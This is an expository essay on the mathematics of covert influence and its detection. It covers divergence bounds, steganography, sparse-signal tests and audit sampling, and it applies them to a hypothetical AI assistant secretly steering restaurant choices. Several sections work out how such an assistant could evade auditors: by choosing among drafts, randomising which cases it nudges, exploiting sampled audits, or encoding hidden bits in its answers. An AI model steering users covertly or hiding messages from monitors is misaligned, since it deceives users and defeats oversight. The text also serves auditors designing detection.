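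Keeping the best of several answers is also an easy way to steer. The divergence for the best of *k* answers is at most ln *k* − (*k* − 1)/*k*, or 0.64 nats for four answers. If the scores are normally distributed, that divergence allows a gain of at most 1.13 standard deviations, and keeping the best of four gains 1.03. An assistant that secretly kept whichever of four drafts best suited its purpose would therefore get about 90% of that maximum.

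### A limit on the probability of any event

By definition, an intervention can change the probability of any event the watcher can observe by at most the total variation distance. This limit holds for every distribution and every kind of intervention. If the best test's two error rates add up to 0.9, the intervener has changed the probability of each such event by at most 10 percentage points.

With 250 extra answers, the chance of an A majority rises by 19 points, close to the limit of 20. A watcher trying to minimise the sum of its false alarm and miss rates would therefore do almost as well knowing only which chain won as it would with the whole log. It would accuse whenever A won, raising a false alarm in half of the cases without an intervention and missing 31% of interventions. With 1,500 extra answers, the limit is 87 points, but the chance of an A majority rises by only 50 because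 it starts at 50% and cannot exceed 100%.

Suppose the intervener raises the probability of an outcome from 1% to 99%. A watcher who makes an accusation whenever the outcome occurs will raise a false alarm in 1% of cases without intervention and miss 1% of interventions. Complete undetectability would require a total variation distance of zero, which would leave the probability of every watched event unchanged. Reliable steering is therefore incompatible with complete undetectability if the watcher can see the outcome and knows how likely it normally is, even if the nudge reaches the outcome through a chaotic system. Watchers who see only a sample, or don't know which outcome to suspect, can do much worse.

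Reliable steering leaves less evidence when the outcome was already likely. Suppose steering raises an outcome's probability from 50% to 90%, and a watcher who sees only that outcome infers steering whenever it occurs. The watcher would raise a false alarm in 50% of unsteered cases and miss 10% of steered ones, so one such event would hardly justify an accusation. But people also have the most reason to suspect a small push when outcomes are evenly balanced.

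The total variation distance also limits how far an average can move. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, if a quantity is confined to a range of width *M*, its average can change by at most *M* times that distance, and so by at most *M*√(*D*/2). This limit is often very loose. The number of A answers can be anything from zero to a million, so a divergence of 0.125 nats gives a limit of 250,000 extra answers. The fluctuation-response inequality gives 250, because it depends on how much the total usually varies, which is only a few hundred either side of its average.

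### Limiting an AI's impact by limiting divergence

If an AI can't have much leverage without leaving evidence, perhaps people could keep its impact small by requiring that its effects be hard to detect. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose this as one possible definition of low impact. For example, if nobody today could tell from all the surviving evidence whether a particular person existed in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. For an AI, they compare the future in which it is switched on with one in which the switch fails. They suggest penalising the AI more if an ideal observer would need fewer randomly sampled facts about the world, perhaps 50 years later, to tell the two futures apart.

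They reject KL divergence as the measure because it is infinite if anything in the data proves that the AI was on. Comparing the AI with another AI, instead of with no AI, avoids this problem. Bostock (2024), in *To limit impact, limit KL-divergence*, suggests running a powerful model of unknown safety alongside a weaker trusted one and blending their output probabilities so that the result stays within a fixed KL divergence of the trusted model.

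This would also limit the divergence between the resulting futures, because of the data processing inequality. If the AI affects the world only through its outputs, nobody can distinguish the futures better than they could have distinguished the outputs. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the same reasoning to describe commercial AI systems. It treats the developer's restrictions as a divergence budget. Customers can change the system's behaviour within that budget by prompting, but they cannot enlarge it.

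AI developers already use KL divergence in a related way. When they train a language model to earn a high reward, they commonly maximise

average reward − *β* × KL divergence from the original model,

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the stealthy intruder's objective in Patil and colleagues' work on control systems. The solution is also the same: multiply the original probability of each possible output by an exponential function of its reward, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The usual purpose of the penalty is to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward, and not to make it undetectable.

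*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) gives evidence that this divergence tracks some unwanted side effects. When models were trained on new tasks, their KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, determined how much of their earlier ability they lost.

A divergence limit protects much less well against rare disasters. One reader of Bostock's proposal objected that even if the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone, the penalty for doing it is just the logarithm of a trillion, about 28 nats. Even a budget of 0.02 nats could let an optimiser raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 0.29%, nearly 3,000 times its original value. The watcher would hardly ever see any sign of this, because the event would still not happen about 99.7% of the time. Bostock acknowledges that the guarantee against catastrophe is weak.

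Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how an AI might exploit this. They consider a base model that imitates trusted people. Its training data doesn't settle what these people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so a good imitator gives some probability even to things they would never do, especially simple things. A model optimised for reward can then adopt one of these behaviours while diverging only modestly from the base model. More training data helps only extremely slowly, because simple new situations keep arising.

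One experiment tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and a trained agent played the teacher, earning a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The agent was limited to a total of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). It learned to say nothing, and the student then often said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its allowed divergence on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence. When another language model compared the transcripts, it rated the original teacher above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

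With ten nats of divergence, an agent can always do something that the base model would do only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent in this way, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. They propose a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The experiment shows why total divergence matters more than divergence per token. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the silences were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower.

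Limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence. With a total variation limit of 0.1, an optimiser could give a 10% probability to an act that the trusted model would never perform. Any finite limit on KL divergence rules out such an act, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when an outcome has *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, an optimiser can raise the average by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that losses exceed any value *t* above 1 with probability 1/*t*², which gives an average loss of 2. An intervener then raises the probability of a loss above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million. The average doubles to 4, but the KL divergence is only about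 0.000013 nats. The fluctuation-response inequality sets no limit here because the natural variance is infinite.

Kwa and colleagues show that when the tails are light, the change in the average goes to zero as the divergence does. The reward models they examined appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but a model that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points of reward for 13.35 nats of divergence.

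When a distribution has light tails, a hidden nudge can't move its average far, but it can still move the extremes a lot. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that two distributions can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still differ greatly in their worst cases. In its example, the baseline probability of exceeding a value *x* is e^(−*x*), so the value exceeded with a one-in-a-million probability is about 13.8. Giving a two-in-a-million weight to much larger values raises that threshold by at least 10, while the divergence is at most 0.00003 nats.

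Developers may also measure the wrong divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that the usual penalty compares the actions a model takes, while people care about the situations those actions lead to. They penalise differences in how often the model reaches each situation, using the chi-squared divergence. This is the square of the likelihood-ratio term in Genthon and Lacoste's inequality, and it penalises making rare things common far more heavily than KL divergence does. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation, and in language-model training, their penalty did better on the true objective than penalising differences in actions. A commenter in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* similarly argues that the penalty keeps a language model's sentences natural but may do little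 to restrain its long-term plans.

Limiting each AI separately does not limit what many of them do together, a risk that Armstrong and Levinstein also raise. Suppose 100 assistants each answer a million of the restaurant requests and each add 250 A answers. An auditor who checks one assistant has a 13% chance of catching it, again with a 5% false alarm rate. Together, the assistants add 25,000 answers to a total whose natural standard deviation is 5,000, so *d* is 5. An auditor who combines the logs would almost certainly notice.

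## Are many weak interventions harder to detect than a few strong ones?

An intervener who wants to move a total by a given amount can push every observation slightly or push a few of them hard. If each push moves the total in proportion to its size, slight pushes everywhere leave the least evidence, because the evidence from each push grows with the square of its size. Doubling the size of the pushes and halving their number produces the same total shift but twice the evidence.

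This assumes that the watcher knows which observations to check. An intervener can instead pick *k* of the *n* observations at random, nudge each by *a* standard deviations and keep the choice secret. As long as the nudges stay well below 2 standard deviations, the KL divergence is then about

(*k*²/2*n*) × (exp(*a*²) − 1).

The table shows five ways to add 500 to the total of a million observations that each have standard deviation 1. This shift is half the total's natural standard deviation.

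| Observations nudged | Size of each nudge | KL divergence if the watcher knows which ones (nats) | KL divergence if the watcher doesn't (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 125 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 1 | 250 | 0.21 |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 1,250 | about 350 |

If the detector doesn't know which observations were nudged, concentrating the influence in fewer, moderately larger nudges makes it only slightly easier to detect. Nudging one observation in a thousand by half a standard deviation leaves 14% more evidence than spreading the same total shift over all of them. The evidence rises steeply once the nudges exceed about one standard deviation, because they start to produce values that the baseline rarely produces.

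A yes-or-no outcome, such as the restaurant assistant's choice, has no unusual values, so a few strong interventions are no easier to detect than many weak ones with the same total effect, provided the occasions are chosen at random and kept secret.

The least detectable plan also uses unequal nudges when some observations are noisier than others. It makes each nudge proportional to the observation's variance, so an observation with twice the standard deviation gets a nudge four times as large.

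### Spreading a message over many images

Researchers in steganography have tested the same choice on photographs. A sender with many images can fill a few of them or hide a little in each. Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, modelled a watcher whose detector estimates how full each image is, with some random error, and who then combines the estimates. The sender's best plan depended on how the watcher combined them:

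- If the watcher counts the images with a positive estimate, the sender should fill as few images as possible. A full image adds at most one to the count, and so does a slightly altered one.
- If the watcher averages the estimates, the allocation makes no difference.
- If the watcher uses a likelihood-ratio test, the sender should spread a small message over every image but concentrate a large one. The switch came at somewhere between 0.1% and 0.5% of the images' total capacity.

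The last result differs from the table above because Ker's detector had errors with much fatter tails than a normal distribution. It sometimes gave a very high estimate for a clean image, so one extreme estimate was weaker evidence of a hidden message. Experiments with 14,000 photographs and messages of 0.1% to 1% of capacity confirmed that concentrating the message in fewer images was safer against the likelihood-ratio test.

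Ker also found a reason to spread hidden data evenly across many images. On some kinds of image, the detector overestimated the amount of hidden data in clean images by 0.5% of capacity or more, and a thin, even spread looks exactly like this error. A watcher who allows for an unknown error of this kind can still notice a cluster of images filled to capacity, but not an even spread.

Pevný and Ker (2014), in *Universal Batch Steganalysis*, ran a more realistic test with pictures from a social network. They simulated one user hiding a message among 100 to 1,600 innocent users, each with 100 images, and looked for the user whose images differed most from everyone else's. When they compared users by the average of their image statistics, the sender who filled as few images as possible was hardest to find. The change in an image's statistics grew more slowly than the amount of data hidden in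 it, so a few full images shifted the average less than many part-filled ones. A comparison that gave more weight to large deviations did better against this sender, while a different comparison did better against a sender who spread the message out.

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) pointed out that neither side therefore has one fixed plan that is best against everything the other might do. A watcher gains by working out the sender's plan. Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019) found that a watcher who could tell a few well-known spreading strategies apart detected more than a watcher who only averaged the scores.

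More recent senders take account of differences between images. *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2021) plots how detectors' scores change as more data is hidden in an image. For some images the score rose steeply, and for others it hardly changed even when the image was nearly full. A sender who has a detector can find the images that barely affect its score and hide the data in those.

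Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, measured how much this helps. In their model, detectability is the sum of the squared shifts in the detector's scores, so an image that causes no shift adds nothing. When the sender and watcher used the same detector, the longest safe message grew roughly as the 0.8th power of the number of images, up to 4,096 images, instead of as the square root. They attribute the faster growth to the sizeable share of images whose scores barely shift.

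The advantage depends on the sender knowing the watcher's test. When the sender used an older, weaker detector to choose which pictures to fill completely, and the watcher used a neural network, the exponent fell to between 0.13 and 0.40. That sender would have done better to spread the message evenly, which gives the square-root law's exponent of 0.5.

### Detecting a few strong effects among a million observations

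Statisticians have worked out exactly when a watcher can detect a few secretly chosen nudges. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) models *n* normally distributed observations, each with standard deviation 1. The baseline mean is zero, but an intervener may have raised the mean of a small random fraction *ε* of them to *μ*. One of the paper's examples is a covert radio system that slightly raises the power on a few frequencies and keeps changing which ones.

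To compare cases of different sizes, they write the fraction as *ε* = *n*^(−*β*) and the nudge as *μ* = √(2*r* ln *n*). A larger *β* means fewer affected observations, and a larger *r* means stronger nudges. At *r* = 1, a nudge is about as large as the highest value that chance alone would produce among *n* observations. The detection boundary is

- *r* = *β* − 1/2, if *β* is between 1/2 and 3/4,
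- *r* = (1 − √(1 − *β*))², if *β* is between 3/4 and 1.

As *n* grows, the sum of the best test's error rates approaches zero if *r* is above the boundary and one if it is below. Ingster derived this result first and Jin found it independently, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021).

Suppose an intervener nudges 250 of a million observations. Then *ε* is 0.00025 and *β* is 0.60, so the boundary is at *r* = 0.10 and the nudge there is

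*μ* = √(2 × 0.10 × 13.8) ≈ 1.67.

The 250 nudges add about 416 to the total, whose natural standard deviation is 1,000. If fewer observations are nudged, each nudge can be larger, but the combined influence that can stay hidden is smaller.

| Observations nudged | Nudge at the boundary | Total shift | Total shift in natural standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.67 | 416 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.15 | 215 | 0.21 |
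| 10 | 3.11 | 31 | 0.03 |

The boundary is sharp only for very large *n*. With 250 nudges of 1.67 among a million observations, the KL divergence is about 0.47 nats, and the best test's error rates sum to about 0.63. Nudging all million observations equally could, for the same divergence, move the total by about 970, more than twice as far as the 250 nudges do.

The best possible test here is a likelihood-ratio test, but it requires the watcher to know in advance how many observations the intervener nudged and by how much. Donoho and Jin's test, called *higher criticism*, needs neither. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young scientist proud of finding 11 significant results at the 5% level. The scientist had run 250 tests, so chance alone would have given about 12.5. Higher criticism makes the same check at every level at once:

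1. For each observation, calculate its p-value, the probability that the baseline would give a value at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. For the *i*-th smallest, *p*, compare the fraction of p-values that are this small, *i*/*n*, with the fraction expected by chance, which is *p* itself. Divide the difference by its standard deviation to get the score √*n* × (*i*/*n* − *p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).
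4. Take the highest score among, say, the smaller half of the p-values.
5. Accuse if this score passes a critical value.

The smallest p-values make the score erratic, so Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, often recommend leaving out any below 1/*n*. With those left out, the critical value for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 3.3 with 125,000 observations and rises very slowly with *n*.

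Suppose the intervener nudges 250 of a million observations upward by 3 standard deviations each. The total moves by 0.75 of its natural standard deviation, so a watcher who tests the total at a 5% false-alarm rate has a 19% chance of detecting the intervention. But under the baseline, about 32 observations would exceed 4 standard deviations, give or take 6, and the nudges add about 40 more. That gives a score of about 7 at that level, so higher criticism would almost certainly detect the intervention.

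Even with proof that somebody had interfered, the watcher couldn't say which observations had been nudged. Nearly half of the observations above 4 would be there by chance, and about 210 of the 250 nudged ones would be below 4.

For nudges near the boundary, the watcher should usually look around 2*μ*. Nudged observations are most common around *μ*, but both kinds become rarer farther out, and innocent ones do so much faster. With 250 nudges of 1.67, the watcher would look above 3.33, where the baseline alone produces about 434 observations, give or take 21. The nudges add only 12, too few to distinguish from that variation.

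Donoho and Jin proved that, for large *n*, higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary. Looking only at the highest observation works equally well when *β* is at least 3/4, which for a million observations means about 32 nudges or fewer. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) tested both methods in simulations with counts instead of normal readings, and found higher criticism clearly better for moderately rare effects and the highest observation better for very rare ones. The theoretical boundary was fairly accurate, but less so for the rarest effects.

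### When a few strong interventions win

So far, every observation has counted equally. Suppose instead that one of the million restaurant requests is for a banquet worth 1,000 ordinary meals. The best plan makes each nudge proportional to the number of meals at stake. For a KL divergence of 0.125 nats, the assistant would raise the chance of chain A to about 68% for the banquet and to 50.018% for everything else. Chain A would gain 354 meals on average, compared with 250 if the assistant nudged every request equally.

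If the auditor treats all requests alike, the assistant can do better by giving the banquet to A. On average, this gains 500 meals and adds half an A answer to the log. To gain 500 meals from ordinary requests, the assistant would have to shift the total by one natural standard deviation, and an auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the shift 26% of the time.

A watcher who knows which requests matter most can test those separately. One banquet going to A would prove little, since an honest assistant would choose A half the time. But the chance that an honest assistant would send ten out of ten banquets to A is about one in a thousand. Pivotal interventions are therefore hardest to detect when they are rare or when the watcher can't tell which decisions were pivotal.

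A few strong nudges can also work better than many weak ones when weak nudges have disproportionately little effect. A discount too small for customers to notice won't change what they buy, however many of them receive it. If the watcher knows where to look, the evidence grows with the square of the nudge's size, so concentrating helps only if the effect grows faster than the square. If the intervener chooses the places secretly, concentrating helps, up to a point, whenever the effect grows more than proportionally. For an effect that grows with the square of the nudge's size, the formula at the start gives a best size of about 1.3 standard deviations.

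Some acts carry a risk of exposure that doesn't depend on their size. A colleague might notice, or an accomplice might talk. Suppose each act has a 0.1% chance of being exposed in this way, and the intervener again wants to move the total of a million observations by 500. A statistical watcher accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and doesn't know which observations to check. The intervener's overall chance of being caught is then

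- about 68% with 1,000 nudges of 0.5,
- about 49% with 500 nudges of 1,
- about 65% with 250 nudges of 2.

With more acts, exposure is the main danger, and with fewer, the statistics are. Nudging all million observations would make exposure practically certain.

Concentrating the influence in a few strong pushes can be safer when the watcher uses the wrong test. A watcher who checks only the average can't tell many weak pushes from a few strong ones with the same total, so the intervener can choose whichever suits its other aims. If the watcher only counts how many observations are above zero, a few strong pushes are harder to detect. In the earlier example, 250 nudges of 3 would add about 125 to that count, while the same total shift spread evenly would add about 300. But relying on the watcher to use the wrong test is risky, because they could easily switch to higher criticism, which needs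 no extra data and little more computation than sorting a list.

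## How does the limit change when the watcher lacks knowledge or data?

The square-root law applies to a watcher who knows the baseline, holds all the data and knows what sort of influence to look for. But an auditor of the restaurant assistant might have to estimate how often an honest assistant picks A, might see only a small sample of the conversations, or might not know which restaurants the assistant favours. And an intervener who knows the baseline exactly can sometimes leave no evidence.

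### An uncertain baseline

If the auditor has to estimate the honest share of A answers from a trusted copy of the assistant, chance affects both the trusted and the suspect counts. With a million answers of each kind, the intervener can add 354 A answers, instead of 250, for the same 13% chance of detection. With only 10,000 trusted answers, it can add about 2,500. An estimate based on 10,000 answers is typically off by half a percentage point, and collecting more suspect answers doesn't improve it. Once suspect answers far outnumber trusted ones, the number of A answers the intervener can add therefore grows in proportion to *n*, the number of suspect answers.

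An auditor who has no trusted answers and no other reason to expect an even split cannot detect a constant bias, because any data the auditor could use to estimate the baseline already contains the bias.

Covert radio has the same weakness. Lee (2021), in *Privacy Rate*, considers a watcher who measures received power but knows the power of the background noise only to within a range, say from 0.99 to 1.01. The sender adds a signal with power just under 0.02. If the watcher sets the alarm threshold below 1.01, noise at the top of the range triggers a false alarm. If the threshold is 1.01 or higher, noise at the bottom of the range plus the signal stays below it. Every threshold therefore fails at some noise level, even with unlimited readings, so the sender no longer has to reduce the signal's power as *n* grows. If the receiver's noise is about as strong as the watcher's, a million channel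 uses can carry about 14,000 bits, compared with 204 in the earlier example, where the watcher knew the noise power.

Lee also finds that taking too many readings makes a watcher's worst case worse. The average of a few readings fluctuates enough to give the watcher some chance of being right at any noise level, but as the number of readings grows without limit, the average settles on the wrong side of the threshold whenever the noise level is unfavourable.

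This guarantee is for the noise level that is worst for the watcher. Lee also considers only a watcher who measures total power, which is not the best test when the noise power is unknown. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) averages over the possible noise levels instead of taking the worst one. The sender can still transmit at a constant rate with a low probability of detection, but that rate falls to zero as the probability of detection approaches zero.

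*Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) shows why. The sender uses the binary symmetric channel described earlier, and silence is again a string of 0s. If everyone knows the flip rate, the square-root law holds. In the paper's other model, the flip rate is drawn at random from a known range and stays fixed for the whole message. Suppose the watcher's rate is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 22%. If the sender transmits a 1 about once in 300 digits, the share of 1s that the watcher sees rises by about 0.2 percentage points, a tenth of the width of the range. The watcher can be sure of a sender only if the share ends up above 22%, which happens about a tenth of the time, so the two error rates sum to about 0.9 for any *n*. For a receiver whose own flip rate stays very close to 10%, the paper's formula gives about 8,400 hidden bits in a million digits and 840,000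 in a hundred million. To halve the detectability, the sender must send about half as many 1s, and so about half as many hidden bits.

The sender's own lack of knowledge can also lower the limit. According to *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020), a sender who doesn't know even a lower bound on the watcher's noise can't safely hide as much as √*n* bits, because the watcher's receiver might be almost noiseless.

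A watcher who doesn't know the noise level can often make up for it by collecting more data. *Covert communications when the warden does not know the background noise power* (2016) considers a watcher with readings from many time slots, only some of which the sender may use. The watcher can often limit the sender to √*n* again by measuring the noise in the unused slots.

Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, therefore study noise whose level the watcher can't learn from past data. They add a jammer, a third transmitter that emits noise at a new random power in each slot without knowing whether the sender is active. The watcher knows how the jammer picks its power but can't infer the power in one slot from the others. Sobers and colleagues prove that the sender can stay covert at a fixed power as *n* grows, whatever detector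 the watcher uses, so the message can grow in proportion to *n*. The jammer could belong to the watcher's own side and be there for some other purpose. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) explains that the jammer has to vary its power because, with enough readings, the watcher could learn a constant noise level and allow for it.

### Common shocks

The jammer's changing power is a common shock, because it moves all the readings in a slot together and doesn't average out. Such shocks also affect many social and economic totals. Bad weather, a news story or a price rise can shift a whole day's restaurant choices in the same direction.

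Suppose unpredictable causes like these make the honest chance of an A answer vary from day to day around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. At a million answers a day, the natural standard deviation of the daily count of A answers is then about 20,000 instead of 500. The table shows how many A answers the intervener can add in one day if it limits itself to half a natural standard deviation.

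| Answers that day | Extra A answers without common shocks | Extra A answers with common shocks of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25 | 103 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,500 | 1,000,000 |

Independent chance still matters when there are few answers. When the number of answers *n* is large, the common shock dominates and the hidden shift grows in proportion to *n*, so the intervener can add about 1% of all answers however large *n* gets.

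The fluctuation-response inequality still holds here, because it limits the shift relative to the natural standard deviation, which the shock has made larger. A shift of half a standard deviation still raises the chance of an A majority from 50% to 69%. With a million answers, the shock therefore lets an intervener gain 40 times as many customers, but it doesn't further improve the chance of winning an even contest.

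Common shocks do, however, allow a hidden shift to affect uneven contests. Without them, a hidden shift could not give A a majority when its honest share was 49%. If the honest share instead averages 49%, with shocks of 2 points, A wins a majority on 31% of days without any hidden shift. A hidden shift of 10,000 answers raises this to 50%.

The watcher can reduce the problem in two ways. If each day brings a fresh shock and the intervener acts every day, the watcher can combine the days, and the number of days takes the place of *n*. Over 100 days, half a natural standard deviation is about 100,000 answers, or 1,000 a day, compared with 10,000 for a single day. The watcher can also compare randomly chosen groups exposed to the same shock, which cancels the shock out. Neither method helps much with a one-time event that affects everyone.

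### Unknown timing

A watcher who knows the baseline may still not know when the sender will transmit. In *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014), the sender secretly uses one of *T* time slots, each with *n* channel uses. The watcher has to check every slot, and the noisiest of many unused slots is much noisier than a typical one. To avoid constant false alarms, the watcher must raise the detection threshold, which lets the sender use a stronger signal. The length of the hidden message then grows as √(*n* log *T*) instead of √*n*.

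This gain is modest, since going from a thousand slots to a million makes the message only about 1.4 times as long. A sender who could spread the message over all the slots would gain far more, so the result matters mainly to senders who must act within a short period.

Suppose the assistant without common shocks steers an event by favouring A on just one day of the year, adding 1,000 answers, or 2 natural standard deviations. If the watcher knew which day to suspect, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this 64% of the time. If the watcher has to check all 365 days and wants a 5% false-alarm rate for the whole year, they must raise the threshold from about 1.6 standard deviations to 3.6. They would then raise an alarm in about 10% of years with steering, compared with 5% of years without it.

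### A sample instead of the whole log

Now suppose the watcher knows the baseline but sees only a random fraction *f* of the observations. The sample contains *fn* of them, so the KL divergence is

*fna*²/(2*s*²),

where *a* is the nudge and *s* the standard deviation of one observation. For the same evidence, each nudge can be 1/√*f* times as large, and so can the shift in the total.

Suppose an auditor reads one in 10,000 of a billion conversations, each of which ends in a choice between A and B. If the choices are independent, the intervener can move the total by 50 natural standard deviations instead of 0.5, because 1/√*f* is 100. That is about 790,000 extra A answers, but only about 79 of them would appear in the auditor's 100,000 conversations, where the number of A answers typically varies by 158.

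| Conversations read, out of a billion | Hidden nudge (percentage points) | Extra A answers | Shift in natural standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 2,500,000 | 158 |
| 100,000 | 0.079 | 790,000 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 250,000 | 16 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00079 | 7,900 | 0.5 |

The largest bias that can go undetected depends on how many conversations the auditor reads, not on what fraction of the total they make up. A sample of 100,000 limits the hidden bias to about 0.08 percentage points, whether it is drawn from a billion conversations or a trillion. Halving that limit requires a sample four times as large.

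Sampling also lets the intervener steer reliably. A shift of 50 standard deviations turns an even contest into a certain win for A, but the auditor has only a 13% chance of noticing it. The limit on changing the probability of an event doesn't apply, because the auditor can't tell from the sample who won. If the final total is public, the auditor can test that too, and the intervener loses this advantage.

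When common shocks dominate, by contrast, the watcher loses very little by reading only a sample. With shocks of 2 percentage points, the share of A answers has a standard deviation of 2.000 points in a billion conversations and 2.006 points in a sample of 100,000.

A sample can also miss a few blatant acts. If the assistant acts blatantly in 1,000 of the billion conversations, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of them. For ordinary restaurant choices, this achieves far less than small nudges, which could have gained 790,000 customers. It makes more sense when a few conversations matter a great deal, and an auditor can respond by reading a larger share of those.

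All these figures assume that the intervener can't tell which conversations the auditor will read. If it can, it can behave honestly in those and do as it likes in the rest. Che and colleagues mention a harder case for the sender, in which it knows that the watcher can tap only some of its links to the receiver but doesn't know which ones. The sender has to spread the message so that any set of links the watcher might tap looks innocent.

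### An unknown target

Suppose an intervener secretly owns one of the two restaurants in each of 10,000 towns and steers customers towards it. The watcher scores each town by how many standard deviations the alphabetically first restaurant's sales are above or below their usual level. Steering moves the score by *a*, upwards in some towns and downwards in others.

A watcher who knows which restaurants the intervener owns can give each town the right sign and add up the scores. To a watcher who doesn't know, each nudge is equally likely to be up or down, and the nudges roughly cancel in the total. The only trace is that the scores vary slightly more than usual. The chi-squared divergence, which is the baseline variance of the likelihood ratio, is approximately

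- *na*² if the watcher knows the directions,
- *na*⁴/2 if the directions look random.

To keep the amount of evidence fixed as *n* grows, the nudge must shrink as one over the square root of *n* if the watcher knows the directions, but only as one over the fourth root of *n* if the watcher doesn't.

With 10,000 towns and a divergence of 0.1, the best test's error rates sum to at least 0.84. If the watcher knows the directions, each nudge can be about 0.003 standard deviations, which raises the combined sales of the intervener's restaurants by 0.32 of their natural standard deviation. Keeping the directions secret allows nudges of about 0.067 standard deviations and a rise of 6.7. These are first-order figures, and the exact rises are 0.31 and 6.6. With a hundred million towns, the rise would still be 0.32 if the watcher knows the directions, but 67 if they are secret.

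A radio sender's secret pattern of additions and subtractions stays hidden for the same reason, but it only carries a message. Here the pattern is itself the target, because the intervener profits from exactly the sales it pushes up. The 6.7 standard deviations don't violate the earlier limits, because the watcher has no data on who owns what.

The steering stays hidden only if the secret is kept and hard to guess. If an ownership register leaks years later, anyone with the old sales figures can add them up with the right signs and find a rise of 6.7 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in a hundred billion cases. Even without a leak, a watcher with a million candidate lists of restaurants, one of them correct, could test each list and accuse only when the result exceeds 5.3 standard deviations. This would keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% and detect the steering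 about 90% of the time.

In covert communication, the sender and receiver need to share a secret key. Yan and colleagues report that, for channels with a finite set of signals, a key of order √*n* bits is enough, and that the sender needs no key if the receiver has a better channel than the watcher. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015), in *Hiding Information in Noise*, point out that the two sides can't use public-key cryptography to agree on a key over a channel that the watcher monitors, because the exchange would reveal that they mean to communicate. An intervener who acts alone avoids this problem, since nobody else has to know the target. Several interveners, or several copies of an AI, would need a shared secret to push in the same directions.

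A single unlikely outcome raises a similar problem for the watcher. An event with a probability of 0.1% is strong evidence of intervention if the watcher suspected in advance that an intervener wanted it. But suppose there are 10,000 such events, all independent and equally plausible as targets. About ten would happen without any intervention. An intervener who makes one more happen raises that event's probability from 0.1% to 100%, but only adds one to the count the watcher sees. The best test's error rates sum to about 0.87. Calculating afterwards how unlikely the event was proves little, because the watcher could do the same for any of the ten or so others.

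A watcher can often narrow the list by asking who had a motive and the means. If only ten of the 10,000 events would benefit a known suspect, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of those ten would happen without help. The watcher has to draw up this shorter list before looking at the outcomes, or at least without being influenced by them.

### An intervener who knows the baseline exactly

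Suppose an honest restaurant assistant chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, and somebody replaces the tosses with the bits of an encrypted message. If the key is perfectly random, used only once and as long as the message, then to anyone without the key the bits have exactly the same distribution as fair coin tosses. The distribution of answers therefore doesn't change, the KL divergence is zero, and a million answers carry a million hidden bits. This is perfect steganography in Cachin's sense. Che and colleagues cite Wang and Moulin's work on its capacity, in which the length of the hidden message grows in proportion to *n*.

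The baseline doesn't have to be even. If an honest assistant picks A 60% of the time, the sender can use this rule:

- If the message bit is 0, answer A.
- If the message bit is 1, answer A with probability 20% and B with probability 80%.

Half the bits are 0, so A appears 50% + 10% = 60% of the time, as it should. A receiver who sees B knows the bit was 1, but one who sees A knows only that it was probably 0. Each answer conveys about 0.61 bits on average, so the sender needs an error-correcting code. A *coupling* is a rule that matches messages to outputs without changing the probabilities of either. A *minimum-entropy coupling* adds as little unnecessary randomness as possible, so the output reveals as much as it can about the message. This approach can come close to 0.97 bits per answer when applied to long blocks of message bits, which is all the randomness in a 60–40 choice.

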